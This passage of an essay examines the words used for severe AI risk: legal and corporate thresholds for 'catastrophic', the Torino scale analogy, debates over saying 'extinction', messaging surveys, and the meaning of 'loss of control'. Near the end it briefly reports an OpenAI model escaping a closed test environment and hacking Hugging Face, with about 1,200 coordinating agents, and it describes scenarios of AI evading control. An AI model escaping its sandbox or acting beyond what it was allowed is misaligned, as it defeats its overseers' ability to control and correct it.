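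A shorter way would be to choose a noun that conveys the size. In the discussion under Krueger's 2023 post, one commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "disaster", which lacks the connotations that Krueger disliked. Rob Bensinger replied that if someone deliberately uses AI to kill lots of people, that is a disaster too. The commenter agreed, and thought it an advantage to describe what happened separately from deciding who was responsible. "Global AI disaster" is shorter than the 2017 phrase and sounds at least as large, but it doesn't convey that nobody intended the harm, which was the reason for choosing "accident".

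### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Much of this would matter less if "catastrophic" named a definite size, because the speaker could point to the definition. Among the many existing definitions, Bostrom and Ćirković's excludes an event that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, from global catastrophes, and includes one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion. They deliberately left the range between these vague and saw no need yet for an exact cut-off.

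Readers still took the book to set a threshold. Baum (2009), in his *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, reported that the editors defined global catastrophes as events causing roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage "or more", which turns a clear example into a minimum. In 2018, Baum and Anthony Barrett gave the threshold as a range, from 10,000 to 10 million deaths. That is closer to the book, but it still treats the editors' grey area as a threshold. Other authors have set the threshold at the death of a tenth or a quarter of humanity.

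Legislators use much smaller numbers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most heavily trained AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Helping with a biological weapon is misuse, so the legal term doesn't imply an accident.

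New York has adopted the same figures. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act or replace it entirely with California's text, and the compromise took much of its wording from California. The legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the amended definition, which again specifies more than fifty people or more than one billion dollars. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027.

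The AI companies' definitions fall between those of the lawyers and the philosophers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as its example of catastrophe in the 2023 version, which the company has since rewritten. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a similar policy, used almost the same figures in its April 2025 edition but applied them to "severe harm". Its 2023 edition had used the term "catastrophic risk".

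*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranks harmful events by severity. An "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A "serious AI incident" involves a death, serious harm to health, or comparably grave damage of another kind. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. The OECD calls events that could cause harm but haven't yet "AI hazards" or "serious AI hazards".

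| Text | Term | Harm that is large enough | Size relative to 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 1 |
| RAISE Act, New York (as amended) | Catastrophic risk | As in California | 1 |
| Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 (2023) | Catastrophic event | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 40 or more |
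| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | 40 or more |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order | About 60,000 or more |
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage is clearly enough | 200,000 |
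| Grey and Segerie | Catastrophic risk | About 10% of the world's population affected | 16 million (people affected, not deaths) |
| OECD (2024) | AI disaster | A community or society disrupted, perhaps beyond its ability to cope | No number |

Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 example of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times California's figure of 50. Extinction would mean about 8 billion deaths, which is 800 times the 2008 example and 160 million times California's figure. An official in Sacramento who hears "catastrophic" may therefore think of an event about as deadly as a single airliner crash, while an academic thinks of a bad pandemic.

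The rows also differ in what they measure. Grey and Segerie count people affected, so mass unemployment that destabilised several large economies could qualify without killing anyone. California's law would not treat it as catastrophic, since nobody could trace it to a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but would be a local event for Grey and Segerie, whose lowest level covers harms to hundreds of thousands of people.

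Low thresholds make sense in a statute. California's definition determines what a large developer must assess and report, including in summaries that it normally sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. A duty that began at 10 million deaths would come too late to be useful. The lower threshold triggers paperwork while the damage is still limited, and doesn't imply that legislators think 51 deaths is the worst AI could do. But philosophers use "catastrophic risk" for much larger disasters, so quoting the law doesn't by itself show that governments now take risks on that scale seriously.

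The figure also changed while the bill was going through the legislature. In July 2025, an analysis for the California Assembly (2025) described catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill's definition at that stage covered death or serious injury to more than 100 people, so the analyst's summary made the threshold sound higher than it was. By the time of a later analysis for the California Assembly, the number had fallen from 100 to 50, but the adjective was still "catastrophic."

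Kasirzadeh thought Anthropic's thresholds lacked a clear and rigorous justification. She asked why the line should fall at 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, and who has the authority to decide, since such choices put a value on human life. If we treat the two halves of each threshold as equivalent, the definitions imply very different values: $20 million per person killed or injured for California's, $1 million per death for the 2008 example, and about $100 million for Anthropic's, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means 200. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend to set a price on life, but a company whose product was more likely to cause expensive damage than deaths would care which threshold applied to it.

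Kasirzadeh also worried that a developer could manipulate the definition by arguing for a higher death toll, so that its system fell into a lower class of risk and escaped stricter rules. Publishing a numerical threshold doesn't prevent this if interested parties help to choose it.

### When the adjectives change places

Writers who give no number seldom distinguish between the adjectives they use. Swoboda and colleagues, who are mostly philosophers, complain that it is often unclear whether "extreme", "large-scale", "catastrophic" and "existential" refer to different categories of risk or to the same one. Their examples include people who warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, in "AI and Catastrophic Risk", seems to use "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms for the term in his title. A well-known overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses both "catastrophic"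 and "existential" without defining the difference. They also report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith does not define existential risk in a paper with the term in its title, though he focuses on scenarios in which AI takes power from humanity and extinction follows.

The critics are just as imprecise. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objected to the emphasis on existential risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit, but used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, even though a long-term risk needn't be large and a doomsday could come soon. In *Unmasking AI*, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini also argues against the focus on existential risk, and moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without marking the boundaries between them.

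These are a few well-chosen examples, not a count, and they depend on the analysts' reading of whether a writer is treating two words as synonyms. But they include some of the most widely read writers on either side, from whom a newcomer would pick up the vocabulary. If their work uses "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, a newcomer can't learn from it that one is supposed to be worse than the other.

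Swoboda and colleagues propose using "existential risk" primarily for the risk of human extinction, because most of the debate is about extinction. They acknowledge that the philosophical literature also applies the term to the permanent collapse of civilisation and to irreversible dystopias. Their proposal would give "existential" a definite scale, although a speaker who wanted that could simply say "extinction". It would also leave no name for the permanent loss of human power, which many people who fear AI consider about as bad as extinction.

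Philosophers haven't agreed on the wider meaning either. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to" and surveys the plausible definitions. She discusses, among other choices, whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If a badly handled AI system made a good future much less likely without ruling it out, the expected value of the future would fall sharply, but on some readings its potential would survive. The same event could therefore be an existential catastrophe under one definition but not the other.

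### A word with a scale behind it

People who study other dangers have had some success in making words convey size by tying them to a published scale, so that each word stands for a level anyone can look up. The Torino scale for asteroids is a good example because astronomers faced the same two complaints that people make about AI terms: that they hide the danger and that they cause needless alarm.

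The planetary scientist Richard Binzel devised the Torino scale, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. It gives each newly discovered object a whole number from 0 to 10, based on the chance that the object will hit the Earth and the energy of the impact. Each number has a short description, starting with effectively no hazard at 0. Levels 8, 9 and 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen and would cause, respectively, local destruction, regional devastation, and a global climatic catastrophe that may threaten civilisation. "Catastrophe" has a fairly definite meaning on this scale because it describes level 10, and the lower levels have milder names.

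The lower levels of the scale caused trouble. Astronomers can't rule out an impact until they have tracked an object long enough to pin down its orbit, so they often gave a new discovery a low number and withdrew it soon afterwards. Level 1 was originally headed "events meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 "events meriting concern", and journalists reported these objects as causes for concern. In 2005 Binzel and his colleagues reworded the scale without changing how the numbers were calculated. Level 1 became "normal" and levels 2 to 4 became "meriting attention by astronomers", with an explanation that further observations would very probably bring the number down to 0. A few months earlier, the asteroid Apophis had reached level 4, still the highest rating for any object, before better measurements ruled out a feared impact in 2029.

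In 2005 the astronomers could soften their language without hiding the danger, because the number that conveyed it stayed the same. People who replace "existential risk" with "AI accidents" have no such number. The listener has only the term to go on, so a calmer one is likely to convey less of the disaster's scale.

The Torino scale would be hard to copy for AI, though. A Torino number combines size with probability, and astronomers can calculate both from an object's orbit and brightness, but nobody can do that for an AI system. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ enormously, so a rating that combined chance and severity would mostly reflect whose estimate was used. An AI scale would work better if it graded severity alone and the probability were stated separately. The OECD already does something similar. It classifies an event as a hazard or an incident by whether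 the harm has happened, which doesn't require calculating the odds.

Severity would need more than one measure, because a count of deaths leaves out a permanent loss of power and a sum of money leaves out extinction. Grey and Segerie reproduce a grid of Bostrom's that handles this better than a single scale. One side measures scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, and the other measures severity, from "imperceptible" through "endurable" to "crushing". "Crushing" covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life, so a disaster that left everyone alive but miserable under a permanent tyranny would still fall near the worst corner. The grid is clearer than any adjective but hard to fit into a sentence.

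The scale would also need to distinguish among the worst events. The OECD's highest term is "AI disaster", which could mean the paralysis of one city's hospitals or the death of everyone on Earth. The international scale for nuclear events has a milder version of this problem. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both at its highest level, 7, a "major accident", although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material. That scale does show that "accident" can indicate size, since levels 1 to 3 are anomalies and incidents and only events at level 4 or above are called accidents. A similar convention for AI would partly answer the commenter's complaint about "accidents", at least for people who knew the convention.

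Somebody would then have to assign the levels. Astronomers at separate centres calculate impact risks independently and can check one another's results. Independent checks would be harder for AI, because developers have a commercial interest in the rating and currently hold much of the information about their own systems. Kasirzadeh recommended that international, multidisciplinary working groups justify the thresholds and decide how often to review them. A severity scale would need at least that much independence, and probably a body with the power to demand records after an incident.

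Finally, the public would have to get used to the scale. Most people know roughly what a category 5 hurricane is because they have heard forecasters use the lower categories for years. Sharkey's scale of accidents was a first sketch of an AI version, but it had no numbers, and he warned that where he placed its examples was debatable and that he meant it only as an illustration. Without agreed levels for the accidents that have already happened, people would have no familiar lower level to compare with "global catastrophic".

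## Saying extinction outright

Someone who thinks AI could kill every human being can say exactly that, without adjectives like "global catastrophic" or a scale to define them. Some of the people most worried about AI have argued for years for speaking this directly, mainly on grounds of honesty. They think softer words mislead listeners about what the speaker believes and suggest that the speaker is ashamed of believing it.

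### A joke name and a one-sentence statement

The bluntest name for the work of preventing an AI catastrophe is "AI notkilleveryoneism", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has used. The glossary entry *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* describes the term as facetious, but it has a serious purpose. "AI safety" can include making chatbots polite or car brakes reliable, but nobody who works on those would describe the job as stopping AI from killing everyone. The name also makes clear to newcomers how bad the accident might be.

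"AI notkilleveryoneism" never became the usual name for the field. It is long and awkward to say, and the "-ism" makes an engineering problem sound like a creed. Its humour also conflicts with the argument for bluntness, because people often joke about beliefs they are slightly embarrassed to hold.

Some think even this name understates the stakes. In spring 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky replied that a pause was not enough. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023), a short blog post, welcomed how openly people could suddenly talk about the danger after that. But the writer still found it weird to talk about stakes "higher than merely killing all humans", presumably meaning the loss of everything humanity might have become. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* makes a similar complaint about the word "safety". It argues that the real goal is for the long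 run to go well, and that the field should drop the label if it leads researchers to settle for an AI that is safe but useless.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

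CAIS explained in a brief preface that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI. It wanted to open up that discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. "Extinction" suits both purposes because everyone knows what it means. Definitions of "catastrophic" vary so widely that signing a statement about "catastrophic" risk could have meant almost anything, and "existential" would have needed explaining.

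The sentence is still less blunt than it looks. It gives no probability, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 95% can both sign. It doesn't describe how AI would kill anyone or what governments should do, and it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. These omissions probably made it easier to sign. The comparison with nuclear war may have reduced public support, since Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common objection was that other priorities matter more.

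### What soft words reveal about the speaker

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* makes the fullest case for bluntness. Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote the post in 2025, about two and a half months before he and Yudkowsky published their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares observes that people are very good at picking up social cues. Listeners tend to treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. So someone who mentions extinction timidly and gets a funny look has learned little about how people would react if they said it with confidence. Soares suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at departing from the consensus for evidence that their audience would react badly.

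Soares also objects when people who are worried about superintelligence talk to officials about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons instead, because that sounds more palatable. He thinks this wastes the meeting and confuses officials who are trying to understand the situation. It can also antagonise people who would have agreed about the larger danger but dislike the smaller proposal. And he thinks listeners can often tell when something is "fishy".

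In the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approved of telling someone that AI "is your most likely cause of death", if the speaker believes it. He disapproved of asking for attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" when the speaker thinks the danger is substantial. He also objected to the word "risk", because he thinks it describes unlikely possibilities. He wrote that a passenger who sees the car heading for a cliff should say "stop", not suggest a talk about "gravity risks". By that standard, the CAIS statement also hedges, because it uses the word "risk".

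Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, which he considers compatible with good manners. A speaker can tell a senator what she believes, add that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap.

His main political example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction. One drafter, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong, arguing that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed. Soares pointed to speeches in which Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance attacked regulation as a gift to China or to established technology companies. To him, the speeches showed that politicians had taken the bill for an attempt to regulate a normal young industry. He thought the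 mistake was understandable, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking companies for annual reports.

Soares admitted that he and the friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the episode couldn't settle the argument. California's SB 53, which sets a low threshold for a catastrophe, became law later in 2025, and that gives the friend's side some support. Soares wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and he could reply that such a law won't do that.

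Soares also offered some evidence that blunt talk works. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official expressed more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares was also surprised by the advance praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement.

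Soares acknowledged that this evidence is selective. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and no member of Congress who had praised it privately would do so in public. The friend who worked on SB 1047 found the endorsements surprising but noted that success in 2025 doesn't show that the same approach would have worked in 2023. The endorsers had also been offered a book-length argument, so their praise is weak evidence of how people react to the word "extinction" in a headline.

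A stronger version of the honesty argument doesn't depend on winning over politicians. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, favours the name "existential safety" for the field and counts difficulty in communicating about the danger as its own type of risk. Critch and Krueger wanted people to pay attention to whether AI researchers feel comfortable expressing their views honestly, to each other and to the public. If every worried researcher uses mild language, each will underestimate how many colleagues are worried. A speaker who softens the message to win over one listener adds slightly to that problem.

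### Bluntness from people who are less sure

Honesty is a reason to use the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only for people who believe it. One reader who commented on *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* thought the title was false but agreed that people should say what they think. In *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast, AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon and then hunts down survivors with drones. Another commenter complained that its authors often described this outcome in "sanitized language", such as saying that AI "could move against humans".

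In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a question about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. A researcher who gave that answer would mislead people by repeating the title, which has no "might" in it, just as Yudkowsky would mislead them by talking only about accidents. Another commenter suggested that people in this position say there is a real case that AI poses an existential risk and that society should be doing more about it. They can easily say this with confidence, but it won't attract as much attention as the title.

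Another commenter warned that people often hear that some unlikely event deserves their attention because the consequences would be enormous, and have learned to ignore such claims. Philosophers call the extreme form of this argument "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined mugger who promises a vast reward at tiny odds. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the matter thinks the chance is really small, but others in the thread named or had met informed sceptics who put it at about 1%. A speaker who believes the chance is 5% or 10% therefore has to explain that this is uncomfortably large, which takes longer than saying that everyone dies.

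Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Soares that people shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they're idiots. He recommended stating concerns plainly while making clear which parts are contentious. Soares accepted most of this. He said he was objecting to people who answer an official's question by wavering over whether the risk is nearer 25% or 90%, when people at both ends of that range consider the race to superintelligence reckless.

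A commenter who takes the 25% view still objected that they couldn't honestly call for the race simply to stop, because a badly designed halt might make things worse. They compared such a call to the Iranian leftists who said the Shah's regime had to end without saying what should follow it. A speaker can avoid this objection by being blunt about the danger without demanding a halt. But a slogan like the book's title nearly combines the warning and the demand, since a listener who accepts it can hardly want anyone to build the AI.

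### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares presented the blunt case to an audience at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of how the audience's views changed. Greg Kestin, who co-wrote the paper and teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the book's argument, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

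About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across anonymous surveys taken before and after. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence in that answer and their agreement with the CAIS statement. Afterwards they reported how much they had already known about the subject.

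The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares summarise this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The change depended strongly on prior familiarity.

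| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining participant had known nothing about the subject. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. Perhaps only the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. The result for experts depends on two people changing their minds and is too weak to interpret, especially as the experts were self-described.

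Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known only a little. Agreement with the CAIS statement, which had little room to grow, went from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The biggest problem is that the audience was self-selected. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and anyone who found the title ridiculous could stay at home. Advocates of milder wording worry about the people who would stay at home. The audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, though that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development. Only 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, agreed with the CAIS statement.

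Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and also that respondents may have felt social pressure to give the answer the speaker hoped for. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the matched sample would overstate the effect.

The survey also had no comparison group that heard the same hour of argument under a title like "Preventing AI Accidents", so the results can't separate the effect of blunt wording from that of the argument or of an attentive moderator. Still, most newcomers who were willing to listen to the blunt case found it more convincing afterwards, and none of the 15 with a little prior knowledge lowered their estimate.

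### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners not to lead with that risk. They come from the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI; the campaign agency Blue State; and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want a public movement large enough to make politicians regulate AI, and they doubt that warnings of extinction can create one.

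Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons, the first of which is mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing view of the world and reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to catch people's attention but provoke this reaction in most of them. They add that people already in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and that they therefore misjudge how everyone else will respond. The same caution applies to the Harvard audience.

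People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they know about this bias. A forecast that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems therefore feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage most easily with things they can relate to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms operate for AI. Their discussion of nuclear weapons also raises a doubt about the first mechanism, mortality avoidance, which would predict that a forceful reminder of death drives people away. They cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion, and explain that many viewers had personal memories of the Second World War. Those memories explain why the danger felt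 real to viewers, but not why the film failed to drive them away.

Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when CAIS published its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. They warn that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action.

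In a more direct test in October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling.

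Jobs ranked first, and children also did well, with the most consistent scores across the three messages. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

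Messages about weapons of mass destruction did relatively well, which is also hard to explain by mortality avoidance. They presumably brought mass death to mind too, yet they did better than messages about inequality, which didn't need to mention death. Familiarity seems a better explanation, since people know what weapons are and have seen governments control them.

The test has a more basic limit as a guide to naming the danger, because it compares topics rather than labels. Trippenbach and colleagues asked whether people would sooner act over jobs or over the end of humanity. Someone could choose jobs and still prefer "extinction" to any softer name for the larger danger. A test of labels would describe the same disaster to everyone, but call it "human extinction" for some and a "global catastrophic accident" for others.

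Wording also mattered within topics. Respondents disliked one mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, mental health averaged about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as they chose them as worst. Each theme had only three messages, so the low score for existential risk may also be partly due to the particular sentences used.

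The scores are also relative. Because respondents had to reject one message in every set of four, some theme had to come last even if all were persuasive. The test therefore can't show that extinction messages put people off, or how many people would act after hearing one. Campaign professionals ran it to decide what a campaign should lead with, and it suits that purpose. They have experience persuading the public, but also a professional interest in finding that the public needs a carefully designed campaign.

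Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also reduce the largest ones. Anger over chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against catastrophic risks. They concede that it could instead end with age limits on chatbots. Soares would expect something like the age limits, since he thinks politicians who hear only about ordinary harms will treat AI as an ordinary industry.

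More recent focus groups suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in July and August 2026 in which American conservatives and liberals used dials to record their reactions to a script as they heard it. The script began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks. In the first round, the section on catastrophic risks cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in support. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The conservatives' reaction is a problem for Soares's advice to invoke Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies when someone is dismissive.

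For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real event. An OpenAI model had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of this, many were horrified, and the catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the script had changed in other ways between the rounds and focus groups are too small to represent the country. But the result fits the point that people need something concrete, and it suggests that speakers can use a real incident for this without leaving out the worst case.

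Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and tighter export controls on chips. A campaigner who wants those policies may not need to mention extinction. Soares, however, wants companies to stop racing towards superintelligence, and fears about jobs or children seem unlikely to persuade people that they should. Much of the disagreement between him and Seismic may come from their different goals.

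### Attention to present harms

Other critics object to talk of extinction even if it persuades people. They fear that dramatic warnings about the future will distract from harm AI is already doing, such as reinforcing discrimination or spreading disinformation. Joy Buolamwini's argument against focusing on existential risk is one example. On this view, a more persuasive term for extinction would make matters worse, because it would draw more attention away from people whom a biased algorithm has already denied a job or a loan.

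Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people and registered their plans in advance, which makes selective reporting harder. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to Neuroscience News. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about the benefits of AI.

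Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate ones. So people don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry about AI, where more fear of extinction would mean less concern about discrimination. Participants generally worried much more about the immediate harms, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments also qualify the case made by Trippenbach and colleagues. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about it, which they shouldn't have done if mortality avoidance made most people reject extinction messages outright. Still, people who feel more concerned may not go on to sign a petition. People worried more about immediate harms, however, which supports Seismic's advice to begin with those.

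Critics of extinction talk can still argue that it competes with other AI concerns for money and political attention, even if individuals can worry about both. A foundation can't spend the same grant twice, and a legislative committee has only so many hearings. If extinction becomes the respectable topic at summits and in research funding, work on discrimination could lose support even though the public cares about it as much as before. Hoes and Gilardi measured the opinions of individuals who had just read some headlines, so we can't tell from their results how editors, officials or funders respond to years of such headlines. Finding out would require following budgets and agendas over time, and separating the effect of extinction talk from everything else that changed in AI.

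## Speaking of loss of control, rogue AI and hostile AI

"Loss of control" describes what goes wrong before a disaster, while "extinction" and "catastrophe" describe how it ends. That makes "loss of control" more useful to someone who has to prevent the disaster. An official who hears that AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't know what to look for, since earthquakes and bank runs cause catastrophes too. If she hears that people might lose control of an AI system, she can ask who is able to shut it down today and whether they will still be able to next year.

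The term also suggests why the harm might be irreversible. Engineers usually find a machine's faults by watching it fail, then repair them. If an AI system can prevent the repair, people may never correct even its first serious fault, and the damage depends on whatever the system goes on to do. This applies whether people survive without any power or die out.

The problem with "loss of control" is that people lose control of things all the time. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), Apollo Research's playbook on loss of control, describes how other industries use the phrase. Car safety regulators apply it to a vehicle that leaves its driver's intended path, aviation authorities to an aircraft that leaves its flight path, and cybersecurity officials to unauthorised access to personal data. A driver who skids often regains control within seconds, and someone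 who knows the phrase from one of these fields may expect the same of AI.

"Loss" also suggests a single moment, so a speaker who fears a gradual loss of control will need to say so. *Signals in the Noise* notes that the early literature on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold, while some later work describes human influence wearing away as people come to depend on AI. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give an example in which people gradually hand over power to groups of AIs that begin to misbehave only years or decades later, when nobody may be able to take the work back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control through over-reliance on AI "passive" and leaves it out of its main section on loss of control.

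### "Permanent loss of control of a hostile AI system"

"Permanent" suggests a large disaster because a system that nobody can ever stop has unlimited time to do harm. But calling a loss of control permanent is a prediction. When a system resists being switched off, its operators know only that they have failed so far, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what supports the prediction.

Stix and colleagues tried to separate the permanence of harm from its size, which is surprisingly hard. They reviewed 130 works, most of which never used the term "loss of control", and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on, four of which ended in human extinction. They then plotted each scenario by its severity and its persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They found it too difficult to put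 a separate price on persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph can't show harm that is permanent but mild, or terrible but brief. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures aren't always equivalent.

"Control" seems simple until somebody asks what kind is meant. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, borrow four kinds from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy:

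- Under explicit control, a system follows orders to the letter, which is dangerous and sometimes impossible, as with the order "Disobey me".
- Under implicit control, it interprets orders with common sense.
- Under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want.
- Under delegated control, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting to be told.

Each step down the list makes absurdly literal obedience less likely but gives the system more freedom to decide what to do. Developers who want a useful assistant have to give up some control deliberately, so "loss" is a slightly misleading word for what follows. Uuk and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where the second or third kind fails and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system.

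"Loss of control" also leaves unclear whose control is lost. If a criminal stole a model, its developer would lose control of it, but the criminal might still control it. "An AI system" implies a single machine, which is how films usually portray AI. The International AI Safety Report refers to "one or more" systems, and in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) used a shared message board.

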